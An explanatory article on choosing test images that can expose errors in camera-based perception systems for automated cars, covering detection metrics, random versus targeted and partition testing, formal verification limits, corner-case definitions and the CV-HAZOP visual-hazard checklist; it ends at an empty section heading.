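# Choosing test images that can expose errors in perception systems

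## Perception functions, test images and the word "relevant"

A perception function is software that interprets sensor data. In an automated car, it processes camera images, often together with radar and lidar (laser ranging) measurements, and outputs statements about the surroundings, such as "pedestrian here". Today the software is usually a deep neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numerical weights that developers adjust using example images. *Semantisch durchsuchbares Datenmanagementsystem für die Entwicklung bildbasierter Fahrsysteme* (Rigoll, 2025), a German dissertation on searchable image collections, describes the usual division of the driving task into perception, planning and control. Perception supplies a model of the surroundings, the planner uses it to choose a path, and the controller turns the path into steering and braking. If perception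 misses a pedestrian, the planner does not take that pedestrian into account.

Developers therefore have to test the perception function, but they cannot test it on every possible image. Rigoll calculates that a camera with 1,928 by 1,208 pixels, three colour channels and 256 brightness levels per channel can produce about 10 to the power of 16,826,546 different images. Almost all of them would look like television static, but there are still far too many meaningful images to run through a network. Testers have to choose, and a sensible selection includes images that could expose an error.

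### One image on its way through a pedestrian detector

A car approaches a pedestrian in a dark coat who is waiting at a kerb at dusk. Light from the sky and a street lamp falls on the coat, the face and the road, which scatter some of it towards the car. Fog or rain may scatter it again on the way. The lens of the car's camera focuses the arriving light onto the image sensor, a grid of small elements in which light releases electric charge. Each element sits behind a colour filter, typically red, green or blue, so it measures only one colour, and the camera estimates the other two from neighbouring elements. The resulting image is a grid of pixels, each with a number for each colour, usually from 0 to 255.

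That grid reproduces the scene imperfectly. Lenses distort the picture, partly because of optics and partly because of manufacturing tolerances, and the sensor adds noise. A camera also captures only a limited range of brightness. Rigoll shows recorded images in which direct sun washes out one region while the area under a bridge is nearly black. If a car is under that bridge, the pixel values may contain too little information about it for any software to recover.

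The detector's only input is the grid. It outputs a list of rectangles, called bounding boxes, each with a class (such as "pedestrian") and a confidence score, typically between 0 and 1. Developers pick a threshold and discard every box that scores below it. A lower threshold means fewer missed pedestrians but more false alarms, so a detector's results always depend on the threshold.

Testers judge the boxes against the ground truth, which is the reference answer for the image. Human annotators draw the reference boxes for recorded images, while the program that renders an image already has the position of every figure. *A framework for the automation of testing computer vision systems* (2021) defines a test case as an image paired with an expected output, and the case passes if the system's output equals the expected one. Comparing boxes requires a tolerance instead of strict equality, because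 even two careful annotators will rarely draw the same rectangle to the pixel.

The common measure for this is intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the area that they cover together:

IoU = area of overlap / area of union

Suppose the reference box around the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, an area of 4,000 pixels, and the detector outputs a box of the same size 10 pixels too far to the right. The boxes share 30 × 100 = 3,000 pixels and together cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000, so the IoU is 3,000 / 5,000, or 0.6. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) gives 50% as an example of the minimum IoU for a match, and by that rule the detector has found the pedestrian. If the box were 20 pixels off, the IoU would be 2,000 / 6,000, or 0.33. The test would then record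 both a missed pedestrian and a false detection, even though half of the detected box overlaps the reference box. Hoss and colleagues doubt that any fixed threshold can produce intuitive matches in all circumstances.

After matching, only counting remains. Suppose four test images show ten pedestrians, and the detector outputs nine boxes, eight of which match a pedestrian.

- A true positive is a pedestrian with a matching box. There are eight.
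- A false negative is a pedestrian without one. There are two.
- A false positive is a box that matches no pedestrian. There is one, or 0.25 per image.
- The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of pedestrians that the detector found: 8 / 10 = 0.8.

Testers often quote precision, the share of the boxes that are correct, next to recall. Here precision is 8 / 9, or about 0.89. It is more natural to count false positives per image than as a percentage of all the places without a pedestrian, because nobody can say how many such places an image contains.

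An error is an output that differs from the ground truth by more than the test allows. *The missing link* (2021), which deals with safety arguments for perception components, calls this a misperception and defines it as a pair of an input x and an output y in which y is not the correct answer T(x). This definition assumes that T(x) is known, but in practice the reference can be wrong too, perhaps on the images where testers would most like to trust it. For *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems*, Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues (2023) interviewed 19 practitioners at five companies, one of whom suspected that annotators mark people less accurately in images of rainy nights than in daytime images.

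### Operating conditions and disturbances

The images a detector has to handle depend on where and when the car is supposed to drive, known as its operational design domain (ODD). *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024) quotes the standard SAE J3016 (2021), which defines the ODD as the "operating conditions under which a given driving automation system [...] is specifically designed to function". These conditions include weather, geography and time of day, and certain features of the road or the traffic that must be present or absent. A mountain road lies outside the ODD of a system built for motorways, so a failure there is not held against the detector, but whoever let the car drive there would be responsible.

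The ODD also gives testers a first way to sort their images. One practitioner told Habibullah and colleagues that developers can classify camera data by the conditions in the ODD to find which ones the data lack. If the model performs badly at night or in snow, they can select more samples from those conditions. But another interviewee asked what it would take to cover pedestrian children, such as a range of box sizes, a range of surroundings, or enough variety among the children themselves. Testers can't answer that question from an ODD that lists "urban roads, day and night, light rain".

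Many things within the ODD can disturb an image, and the literature uses several names for them. A visual hazard is a property of the scene, light or camera that can degrade the output of a vision algorithm. Rigoll mentions the traffic mirror at a junction, where the software can mistake a car's reflection for a real car even if the image is technically flawless. A nuisance factor, such as the colour of a pedestrian's coat, changes the image but should not change the correct answer. Sensor artifacts are changes caused by the sensor or lens, such as grainy noise in a picture of a dark street.

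These groups overlap heavily. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022) finds blur from a badly focused lens in a checklist of visual hazards, listed under the observer, meaning the camera. The blur is therefore both a sensor artifact and a visual hazard. It is also a nuisance factor, since a blurred pedestrian is still a pedestrian, at least until the blur is so strong that nobody could make out a person. The correct answer then depends on the annotators' rule. One disturbance can also cause another. At dusk, a camera needs a longer exposure, which smears moving objects, or more amplification, which adds noise. *Robustness Requirement Coverage using a Situation Coverage Approach for Vision-based AI Systems* (2025) starts from an existing list of thirty noise factors, drops those that do not affect the image content the network processes, and records the dependencies among the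 rest.

Keeping the names separate is still useful in practice. If a tester can treat the coat's colour as a pure nuisance factor, the reference box from the original image also applies to a recoloured one, and no annotator has to check it again. This does not work for a traffic mirror, because adding one puts new objects, or things that look like objects, into the image.

### The random test set and its average

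Most developers start with a large amount of recorded driving rather than with hazards. They have people annotate the recordings and keep a random part, say a fifth, out of training. They then use the network's true positive rate on the held-back images to estimate its rate on further images from the same source.

The estimate is sound only if the test recordings are independent of the training data and resemble later operation. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* (2020) warns that test data which correlate with the training data make a network appear to generalise better than it does. This can easily happen with video, because two frames taken a tenth of a second apart are almost the same picture. A random split of single frames puts near-duplicates in both the training and test sets, so it is safer to hold back whole drives for testing. To make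 the test data resemble later operation, *Engineering problems in machine learning systems* (2019) aims to match their distribution as closely as possible to that of the operational data, in attributes such as weather and time of day. Abrecht and colleagues consider a truly random, independent sample of road traffic very difficult to obtain, mainly because rare events are hard to capture in the right proportion.

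Even when both conditions hold, the score is an average, which can hide poor performance on a small part of the test set. For example, a random test set might contain 1,000 pedestrians, 950 in daylight and 50 at night. If the detector finds 931 of the daylight pedestrians (98%) and 20 of the night ones (40%), its overall true positive rate is 951 / 1,000, or 95.1%. If it missed every pedestrian at night, the overall rate would still be 93.1%, only two percentage points lower.

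Splitting the score by condition reveals the weakness, but the random set contains too few night pedestrians to measure it precisely. Treating the pedestrians as independent cases, the usual 95% margin on the overall rate is about 1.3 percentage points either way. On the night rate, which is based on only 50 pedestrians, it is almost 14 points, so the true rate could be anywhere from roughly 26% to 54%. To narrow that margin with random recordings alone, the developers would have to collect about 19 more daytime pedestrians for every additional one at night.

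According to Hoss and colleagues, providers of public benchmarks mostly want a diverse set of road users and a ranking of algorithms, and the standard scores measure average similarity to a reference dataset without regard for safety. For self-driving cars and medical images, *Deep Nets* (2018) suggests focusing on the worst cases instead of the average loss that underlies machine learning theory. This is reasonable advice, but following it requires some idea of where the worst cases lie, and the paper also says that for most visual tasks it is very hard to isolate a small number of hazardous factors.

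The random set is still needed. Nobody chose its images to expose a particular weakness, so it can reveal failures that no expert thought of. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning* therefore allows for both randomly collected field data and targeted tests for critical cases that testers know or can predict.

### What makes a test image relevant

Targeted tests need a criterion for picking images. A test image is relevant if it falls within the function's intended use and could uncover an error, whether or not the current model fails on it.

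The words "within the intended use" tie the definition to the ODD. A detector can easily be made to fail on random static or an underwater photograph, but such failures matter little for a car. "Could uncover an error" requires a reason to expect an error, such as a dark coat at dusk, which leaves little contrast between the person and the background. Under the last clause, relevance does not depend on the result of any one test run. If the present network draws a perfect box around the pedestrian in the dark coat, the image stays in the test set because the next version of the network may fail on it.

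The word "relevant" has at least two other uses in the same literature, and both can mislead a reader who expects this one. The first use describes objects. In *Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories*, Mori, Storms and Peters (2023) examine which road users a car on a motorway has to perceive, and they count an object as relevant if it can change the set of paths that the car could safely take. Driving datasets use rules of thumb to make a similar distinction. KITTI scores only objects above a certain height in the image, while nuScenes sets a maximum distance for each class. A relevant test image need not contain a relevant object. For example, a pedestrian behind a solid barrier may have no bearing on the car's path, but failing to detect them can reveal that the detector struggles with dark clothing, and it may then miss someone in a dark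 coat at the kerb. Conversely, someone who crosses right in front of the car in clear daylight is highly relevant to planning, but the image may offer no particular reason to expect an error.

The other use comes from image search, where an image is relevant if it matches a query. *CLIPping the Limits* (Rigoll, Adolph and colleagues, 2024) considers a developer who has noticed that the system performs poorly in fog and needs foggy images from a collection without weather labels. The paper's software ranks the images by similarity to a typed phrase and decides where to cut off the list. For the query "rain", in a collection of 8,012 images with 1,000 from the rain class, it returned 442 images, of which 363 belonged to that class. Precision was therefore 363 / 442, or 0.82, and recall was 363 / 1,000, or 0.36. The formulas are the same as in the pedestrian example, but here they count images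 that match a word, and no pedestrian detector was involved. A picture of an empty road in the rain matches the query perfectly but could never reveal a missed pedestrian, though a reflection on the wet asphalt might well produce a false positive.

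## Why relevance means the possibility of an error, and why it guarantees nothing

Faster computers would not make it possible to test all 10^16,826,546 possible camera images. Rigoll imagines a tester who can run as many images every second as there are particles in the observable universe (he uses an estimate of 4 × 10^80). That tester would still need about 8.7 × 10^16,826,457 years. Any real test set therefore contains a vanishingly small share of the images the camera could deliver, which raises the question of what a tester can learn from it.

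A failed image shows that the function makes an error there, but passed images don't show that it is correct on other images. Suppose a detector passes all 10,000 images of a test set. A program that stored those images with their correct boxes and returned nothing for any other image would also pass, yet it would miss every pedestrian in new images. Real networks are not built like that, but the test results alone cannot distinguish the detector from this program. Any conclusion about untested images therefore needs an additional assumption, for example that the test images are a random sample of the images the car's camera will record.

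In *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) distinguish two aims of testing conventional software. Testers who look for failures do well to choose peculiar inputs, while those who want confidence in daily performance need inputs that mimic daily use. Relevant test images serve the search for failures. Rigoll similarly asks that test images reflect the variety of challenging situations, although he takes a list of such situations as given and works on finding images that match them.

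### Why "could" and not "does"

If "relevant" meant that the function fails on an image, testers could not use relevance to choose images, because they would have to run them first. *Proportional sampling strategy* (Chen, Tse and Yu, 2001) points out that nobody knows before testing which inputs cause failures. Afterwards it is easy to describe a group of inputs that would have exposed the fault. Hamlet and Taylor compare this to an archer who shoots first and then paints the target around the arrow.

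A definition based on actual failures would also tie the test set to one version of the network. Suppose version 1 misses the pedestrians in images A and B but finds the one in image C. The developers keep A and B, discard C as too easy, and retrain. Version 2 finds the pedestrians in A and B, but its new weights make it miss the one in C, and no remaining test image reveals this. Such a definition would bias comparisons between networks as well, because version 1 scores zero by construction on a set of only its own failures, and almost any other network looks better. Different models do fail on different images, as later cases show.

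Researchers at Bosch, the car-parts supplier, have published the closest positions. In *Leveraging combinatorial testing for safety-critical computer vision datasets*, Gladisch, Heinzemann and colleagues assume that a test set for a safety-critical application must contain all known, relevant effects, and they care more about each individual test than about an aggregate score. When testers identify a new visual effect, they need new images. In *Testing Deep Learning-based Visual Perception for Automated Driving*, Heinzemann concludes that testing needs several diverse test sets, each with a specific purpose. A 2021 survey of the same title, by Abrecht, Heinzemann and other Bosch researchers, takes the same position. On this view, an effect belongs in the test set because it is known to disturb vision, regardless of how the current model handles it.

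One objection is that "could uncover an error" excludes no images, because no network has an error rate of exactly zero on any kind of image. The definition therefore only works if testers also have a reason to expect an error to be more likely than on an ordinary image. Relevance then comes in degrees, and whether a reason was good is an empirical question that testers can get wrong.

### Three hundred images of glare

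An invented example shows how much a good reason is worth. A low sun produces glare in 1% of the images that a detector will meet in operation. The detector makes an error on 20% of the glare images and on 0.1% of all others. Its overall error rate is therefore

0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% = 0.2% + 0.099% = 0.299%.

About two thirds of all errors come from one image in a hundred.

The testers do not know these rates and can annotate only 300 images. If they draw the images at random, they can expect 300 × 0.00299, or about 0.9 errors, and the chance of seeing none is (1 − 0.00299)^300, or 41%. A random sample of this size contains three glare images on average, and roughly one in twenty such samples contains none. If the testers instead take 300 glare images, they can expect 60 errors. That is enough to see whether the detector mostly misses pedestrians near the sun or falsely detects them in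 reflections, and to check whether a repair worked.

The same 60 errors are badly misleading as a measure of performance on the road. They give an error rate of 20%, about 67 times the true rate of 0.299%. Selecting the images changed the mixture, so the 20% applies only to glare images.

Reweighting can undo the distortion. The testers multiply each group's error rate by its share of images in operation and add the products, which gives the sum above. They also need a measurement from the other 99% of images, which contribute a third of the errors. If they add 3,000 random images without glare and find 3 errors, their estimate is 0.01 × 60/300 + 0.99 × 3/3,000, again 0.299%. Its standard error is about 0.06 percentage points, compared with about 0.10 for an estimate from 3,300 random images, because the extra glare images reduce the uncertainty in the largest contribution.

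This works only if the testers know how common glare is. If the car is sold in a northern country where glare appears in 3% of images, the error rate is about 0.7%, more than double the estimate, although the detector has not changed. The 300 images must also be a fair sample of glare as it occurs. People who search a collection for glare tend to pick spectacular cases. If the detector fails on 40% of those, the weighted sum rises to about 0.5% only because of how the testers chose the images. Each image must also belong to exactly one group, which takes some care when there are also groups for fog, rain and dirt on the lens.

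### What a run without errors supports

Suppose now that a test of n random images produces no error. The true error rate need not be zero, but it is unlikely to be large. If the rate is θ, one random image passes with probability 1 − θ, and n independent images all pass with probability (1 − θ)^n. The tester looks for the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − θ)^n = 0.05

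The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small θ the logarithm of 1 − θ is about −θ, so nθ ≈ 3 and θ ≈ 3/n. After 300 clean random images, a tester can state with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 3/300, or 1%. In the glare example, 41% of random samples would lead to this statement, which would be true, since 0.299% is less than 1%, but not very informative.

Stronger claims require many more images. Supporting an error rate below one in a million at 95% confidence takes about three million images without an error. For 99% confidence the constant is 4.6 instead of 3, so Hamlet and Taylor calculate about 4.6 million successful tests, all drawn from the distribution of real use. They compare this with a systematic test that uses one input from each of 100 categories. Even if all 100 inputs pass and are treated as random, they support only a failure rate below about 1 in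 25. Hamlet and Taylor add that choosing the categories cleverly in no way makes up for the difference.

The bound does not hold for hand-picked images, because the step from one image to n images assumed independent draws from operation. If the 300 images are a random sample of glare images, a run without errors supports an error rate below 1% under glare, but it provides no evidence about the other 99% of driving. If a tester picked the images while browsing, perhaps favouring those where she could make out the pedestrian herself, the 1% does not apply to any population of images. Three hundred consecutive frames from one drive into the sunset amount to little more than one test.

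Repairs create another problem, because developers who find errors on the 300 images will retrain the network until it passes them, and the clean run then reflects the retraining. Hamlet and Taylor see no reason to give tests any further significance once the faults they exposed are gone. They particularly distrust a final release test built from such tests. A random set can become untrustworthy in the same way if the developers consult it after every training run.

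Results on hard images give a cautious bound on a detector's errors elsewhere only if no images outside the set are harder for this particular network. A detector that copes with 300 pictures of glare may often cope with ordinary daylight too, but a network's errors need not match how hard the images look to people. For example, if a developer has just added thousands of glare images to the training data, the detector may handle glare better than wet cobblestones.

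### Partition testing against random testing

Software engineers argued about a general version of this problem long before they tested neural networks. In partition testing, the tester divides all possible inputs into groups, called subdomains, and tests at least one input from each. In random testing, the tester ignores the groups. Most people expected partition testing to be clearly better, because it uses knowledge about the program and random testing uses almost none.

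Duran and Ntafos simulated partition testing and random testing in 1984 and found almost no difference. Hamlet and Taylor repeated and varied the simulation. Their basic case compared one test in each of 25 subdomains with 25 random tests. Each subdomain had a 2% chance of a failure rate of 98% or more, and otherwise had a rate below 4.9%. Partition testing found at least one failure with probability 0.75, and random testing with probability 0.66. Random testing was at least 80% as effective as partition testing in every variation of this model they tried. In the case Duran and Ntafos examined, 32 random tests were as good as 25 partition tests, so a tester who can produce random tests easily may as well do that.

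Hamlet and Taylor then changed one assumption by making subdomains with high failure rates less likely to receive a random input, so that failures tended to occur on rarely used inputs. In one such setting, partition testing reached 0.71 and random testing 0.48. They concluded from this and related experiments that partition testing gains its advantage only from extra sampling where failures are likely, and that dividing the inputs for the sake of order adds little. They proposed "suspicion testing", which concentrates tests on suspect code, such as a routine by the least experienced programmer or one that a designer feels uneasy about. When testing a camera system, a visual hazard is a similar reason to concentrate tests on the images that contain it.

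Weyuker and Jeng (1991), in *Analyzing partition testing strategies*, used mathematical analysis instead of simulation. By Chen and colleagues' account, they showed that partition testing is strong when the partition gathers the failing inputs into a few subdomains, and that it can be many times weaker than random testing when the partition does not. They also found that partition testing is never worse than random testing at finding at least one failure if the subdomains are of equal size and each gets the same number of tests. For example, if day and night images are equally common and the system fails on 20% of night images but no day images, one image from each finds an error with probability 20%, while two random images find one with probability 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the error rate were 10% for both day and night, the two methods would tie at 19%.

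Chen and Yu later extended the safe case to groups of unequal size. Under certain conditions, partition testing does at least as well as random testing wherever the failures lie, if the number of tests in each group is proportional to the group's size. In the glare example, this allocation helps much less than correctly suspecting glare, and a wrong suspicion makes the tests less likely to expose an error. The last row assumes a tester who wrongly suspects wet roads, which this detector handles like any other image without glare.

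| Choice of 300 images | Expected errors | Chance of at least one error |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.9 | 59% |
| Proportional: 3 with glare, 297 without | 0.9 | 62% |
| All with glare | 60 | almost 100% |
| All with wet roads and no glare | 0.3 | 26% |

The wrong suspicion does worse than no suspicion. This is the strongest practical reason to keep a random set next to the targeted ones.

Later studies were more favourable to partition testing. Gutjahr (1999) treated the failure rates as uncertain before testing, which is closer to a tester's real situation, and found that the earlier analyses had systematically favoured random testing by assuming known rates. *A Statistical Assessment of Some Software Testing Strategies* (1998) also rejects some of the earlier conclusions that partition testing is inefficient. Both corrections concern how well the methods find failures, and neither makes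 a test run without failures on chosen inputs evidence about the remaining inputs.

Partition testing could guarantee correctness only if every subdomain were homogeneous, meaning that its inputs either all pass or all fail. One test per subdomain would then be enough. Hamlet and Taylor prove that for a perfect partition of this kind, passing every test is equivalent to the program being correct. But to draw such a partition, a tester would already have to know where the program is wrong. "Pedestrians at night" is not homogeneous for a detector that finds 40% of them. Narrower groups, such as "pedestrians at night in dark coats, partly hidden by a parked car", may come closer, but a description in words doesn't determine all seven million pixel values in an image, so some images that fit it may pass while others fail.

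### What formal verification can prove

Formal verification can prove mathematically that a given network satisfies a stated property for every input in a stated set, including inputs that nobody runs.

A toy detector shows the principle. Its two inputs are the brightness values a and b of two pixels, on a scale from 0 to 1. It computes the score 2a − b and reports a pedestrian if the score exceeds 0.5. On a test image with a = 0.6 and b = 0.4, the score is 0.8, so the detector reports a pedestrian. If each brightness can vary by up to 0.05, the score is lowest when a is smallest and b is largest, which gives 2 × 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.65. This is still above 0.5, so the detector reports the pedestrian for all of the infinitely many combinations in this range. If each brightness can vary by up to 0.15, the lowest score is 2 × 0.45 − 0.55 = 0.35, so the detector fails on the input a = 0.45, b = 0.55.

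Real networks have many layers, and a verifier has to calculate such ranges for each layer in turn. The simplest methods treat the values within a layer as if they varied independently. This makes the calculated ranges wider than the real ones, so a proof can fail even when no failing input exists. Exact methods avoid this by separately considering the cases where each unit is active or inactive, but in the worst case each additional unit doubles the number of cases. Both approaches have difficulty with large networks that process camera images.

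The choice of inputs limits the proof more fundamentally. A verifier needs a mathematically defined set of inputs, typically all images that differ from one given image by no more than a small amount per pixel. For the camera in Rigoll's calculation, letting each pixel vary by up to two brightness levels in either direction already gives about 10 to the power of 4.9 million images, more than any test could cover. But they are all nearly the same picture, with the same pedestrian in the same place, and they make up only about one part in 10 to the power of 11.9 million of all possible images.

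Testers would prefer a proof that covers "every image of a pedestrian at dusk", but nobody has a formula for that set, and allowing larger pixel changes does not produce it. If each pixel value may move up or down by as many as 100 of the 256 brightness levels, the allowed images include some in which the pedestrian has faded into the background, and the original box is no longer the right answer for them. Glare raises the same difficulty, since it can wipe out part of the scene. A proof also applies to only one set of weights, so the developers have to repeat it after every retraining. And if the property requires only that the output stay the same, a detector that misses the pedestrian in the original image can satisfy it by missing the pedestrian in all the others.

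### Other grounds for choosing an image

Testers can also select images because they are representative, rare, critical for driving or poorly covered by the training data. The field has not settled on one criterion. For *Advancing Autonomous Driving System Testing*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) surveyed 100 researchers and practitioners, more than half of them from research institutes. They identified unmet demands, including more diverse corner cases and more comprehensive testing criteria.

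Only representative images support the 3/n bound directly. Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) also make an economic argument for them in *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*. They ask how reliable a program is after the developers have fixed whatever the tests found. Testing under realistic use tends to first find the failures that users would meet most often. A method that finds more failures can deliver a less reliable program if those failures rarely occur. For example, reflections from one type of tunnel lamp might cause errors in half the images in which they appear, but appear in only one image in a million. Fixing them would remove 0.00005 percentage points from the detector's error rate, while fixing the glare would remove up to 0.2 points, 4,000 times as much.

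Frankl and colleagues deliberately measure a fault's importance by its frequency alone, not by its consequences. This is a serious omission for a car, because one missed child can matter more than a thousand false alarms about a distant signpost. The distribution of real use is also hard to obtain. Chen and colleagues note that it is often unavailable for new products, may change over time and differs between users. For example, some owners of a car model may drive in Seville and others in Tromsø.

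Rare images are worth testing because they can expose failures that a representative test will probably miss. Despite their scepticism, Hamlet and Taylor call partition testing the only way to attack catastrophic failures so infrequent that they would otherwise be discovered only in use, when it is too late. Rigoll's examples include a stretch limousine, whose unusual length a driving system has to take into account, and a police officer directing traffic in the middle of a junction. However, rarity is a poor guide to difficulty. A bright pink hatchback is rare, but a detector will probably find it more easily than a grey one in the rain. Glare can make detection difficult, but at 1% it is not especially rare.

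Criticality for driving ranks test images by the consequences of an error. It makes sense to prioritize an image in which an error would lead to a collision over one in which an error would change nothing. *Towards the Quantitative Verification of Deep Learning for Safe Perception* (2022) breaks down an acceptable risk for the vehicle into numerical performance targets for its individual learned components, in the context of ISO 21448, the standard on hazards that arise when a system works as built but is not good enough for the situation. Criticality is the right way to decide how much a given error matters, but it is a weaker way to find errors, because whether the detector fails depends on the pixels, while the danger of a situation depends on speeds, distances and the planner.

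The remaining criterion starts from the training data and comes from a dispute about the term "corner case". An older classification sorts corner cases into five levels. The pixel level covers cases such as overexposure, the domain level covers changes such as fog or an unfamiliar region, and the object level covers cases such as an unknown animal on the road. The scene level covers known objects in an unusual place or number. The scenario level covers patterns over time, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025) object in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases* that such lists are based on what people find difficult rather than on what the network has learned. One publication they cite counts a traffic jam as an anomaly, although some automated systems on the market operate only in traffic jams.

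They propose a definition without examples. An observation x with label y is a corner case if its probability under the training data is close to zero:

P(x, y) ≈ 0

They distinguish a semantic corner case, where something new appears in an otherwise familiar image, from a covariate one, where the whole image looks unfamiliar but its contents are known. For a network trained only on clear-weather city streets, an aeroplane on the road would be a semantic corner case and a foggy street a covariate one. The definition covers most of the older list, except for risky situations that the training data do contain, such as a child who might run out between parked cars. The difficulty there is predicting behaviour.

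An advantage of this criterion is that it gives a reason to expect errors without relying on anyone's imagination. A network has had little opportunity to learn what its training data lack, and developers can look for such gaps before they know of any failures. But someone has to estimate how probable an image is under the training data, and if those data are taken literally as the distribution, every image outside them has a probability of zero. Schmidt and colleagues therefore use stand-ins, such as the distance to the nearest training examples in a network's internal representation, so the result depends on which network supplies the representation.

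The criterion also changes whenever the training data do. Schmidt and colleagues state that a weather condition stops being a corner case once developers train on it. That is sensible for deciding which data to collect next. For a test set, however, fog would come off the list once developers had trained on 5,000 foggy images, even though it still lowers the contrast between a grey coat and a grey street. Under the definition used here, the foggy images stay in the test set.

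## CV-HAZOP, an expert checklist of visual hazards

Besides foggy images, a tester has to work out what else belongs in the test set. Anyone who drives will quickly think of rain, darkness and low sun, but few people will think of a lamp that flickers at 50 Hz or a lens that projects the outline of its aperture into the picture. In *CV-HAZOP* (2015), Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues at the AIT Austrian Institute of Technology in Vienna searched for such effects with a method from the chemical industry.

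### HAZOP in a chemical plant

In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team of specialists examines a design for ways it could go wrong. Qi, Conmy and colleagues summarise the procedure in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (2022). The team divides the plant into nodes, each with its own function, and names the attributes that matter at each node, such as flow or temperature. It then combines these attributes with guide words such as "no", "more", "less" and "part of". Each combination describes a deviation from the design, and the team looks for its causes, the harm it could do and ways to prevent it.

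In a pipe that feeds an ingredient into a reactor, "no flow" could mean that the pump has failed, and "more flow" that a valve is stuck open, making the reaction run too hot. "Reverse flow" is easier to forget. If the pump stops while the reactor is under pressure, the hot mixture can run back into the storage tank, which a non-return valve would prevent. The guide words are mainly meant to prompt engineers to consider deviations like this, which a competent engineer would recognise at once but might not think of unprompted.

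HAZOP assumes that a problem can arise only when something deviates from the intended design. If a pipe has a design flow of five cubic metres an hour, "more" means a flow above that. A street has no design value for its number of lamps, so "more" has no clear reference point, which causes problems later.

### From the light source to the algorithm

Zendel and colleagues modelled vision as a flow of information so that they could divide it into nodes. In their model, light leaves a source, passes through a medium such as air, bounces off objects and reaches a camera. The camera turns it into digital data, from which an algorithm extracts the answer. Information can be lost or distorted at every step, and a hazard is any circumstance that causes such a loss. The analysts filed each hazard under the step where the loss first occurs. Fog is therefore filed under the medium, even though its effect,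 such as a missed pedestrian, only becomes apparent in the detector's output.

The model has seven parts, which the paper calls locations:

- **Light sources**, such as the sun, street lamps and headlights.
- **Medium**, the air or other substance between the scene and the camera.
- **Object**, a single thing with its texture, reflectance and so on.
- **Objects**, the relations between several things, such as one hiding another.
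- **Observer – optomechanics**, the lens, aperture and other optical parts.
- **Observer – electronics**, the image sensor and the conversion into numbers.
- **Algorithm**, the software that interprets the image.

Each location has parameters that describe its state. The medium, for example, has transparency, spectrum (its colour), texture, wave properties such as polarisation, and particles. The analysts combined the parameters, 52 in all, with 17 guide words, counting pairs such as "close / remote" as one. The first seven guide words in the table are standard in every HAZOP, and the analysts adapted or added the others to cover deviations in space and time.

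| Guide word | Example from the paper |
|---|---|
| No | A surface reflects no light at all |
| More | The light has a higher average frequency than expected |
| Less | The medium is thinner than expected |
| As well as | Two lights shine on the same object |
| Part of | Another object hides part of an object |
| Reverse | A light source casts a shadow instead of giving light |
| Other than | A light source emits a different pattern of light |
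| Where else | Light reaches the sensor from an unexpected direction |
| Spatial periodic | A light source projects a repeating pattern |
| Spatial aperiodic | The texture on an object is random |
| Close / Remote | Distant objects appear too small |
| In front of / Behind | One object completely hides another |
| Early / Late | The camera's iris opens too early |
| Before / After | The flash fires after the exposure has ended |
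| Faster / Slower | An object moves faster than expected |
| Temporal periodic | A light flickers at 50 Hz |
| Temporal aperiodic | A light fails at random moments |

This gives 52 × 17 = 884 combinations. For each one, the analysts wrote down what it could mean, how it would affect the scene or the camera, and what risk this creates for the output.

### Three entries, from guide word to risk

The *CV-HAZOP Checklist* begins with the number of light sources. The guide word "More" means that there are more of them than expected, which produces too much light and risks overexposing the whole image. A sensor element can hold only a limited charge, and the camera records everything above that limit as 255. Suppose a pedestrian's pale coat would produce a value of 300 and the wall behind it 340 on a scale without a limit. The camera records 255 for both, so the outline of the coat disappears.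 A second entry for "More" light sources covers the loss of shadows, which can confuse an algorithm that relies on them.

"More" applied to the particles in the medium leads to fog, smoke or spray. The particles scatter light and make the medium less transparent, so object recognition suffers, in some cases severely. In uniform fog, the share of an object's contrast that survives over a distance d is about

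e^(−3d/V)

where V, the visibility, is the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains. A pedestrian 40 metres away keeps 55% of the contrast at a visibility of 200 metres, 30% at 100 metres and 9% at 50 metres. Neighbouring entries deal with particles large enough to look like objects themselves, such as big snowflakes near the lens.

CV-HAZOP derives one sensor artifact by applying "less" to the quality of the observer's electronics. This can mean more thermal noise than expected, which randomly changes the pixel values. The entries list misinterpreted textures and missed small details as risks. Suppose a dark coat has a brightness of 40 and the background 46. If the noise has a standard deviation of 2, a coat pixel is brighter than a background pixel in about 2% of comparisons, and with a standard deviation of 12, in about 36%. A torso covering 400 pixels still stands out because the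 noise averages out over its area, but a hand covering four pixels may not.

### Nine experts, 947 entries and some odd rows

Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report in the magazine *ERCIM News* that nine computer vision experts carried out the analysis over a year. The 2015 paper lists four authors and acknowledges extensive contributions from six other people, three of them from Siemens, which would make ten experts rather than nine.

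At least three of the paper's authors worked through the combinations for each location, then compared and discussed their results. They called a combination meaningless only if none of them found a meaningful interpretation. For instance, "close" and "remote" do not apply to the properties of the camera's electronics. Because one combination can have several meanings, the 884 combinations still produced 947 unique, meaningful entries.

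In the published table, the team handled repeated entries mostly with cross-references. For example, the row for light that is less polarised than expected points to the row for light with no polarisation. Other rows contain only the word "MISSING". The row numbers run past 1,400, but the table contains fewer distinct hazards than rows.

The checklist keeps every interpretation that someone found meaningful, so it includes some strange ones. For example, one row lists "relativistic effects" as a consequence of a light source moving faster than expected, and the next lists a Doppler shift, although no headlight approaches a car fast enough to change colour visibly. Such rows do little harm because a tester can delete them in seconds, but a tester could not recover a hazard that the experts had discarded too early.

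### How an entry becomes a test image

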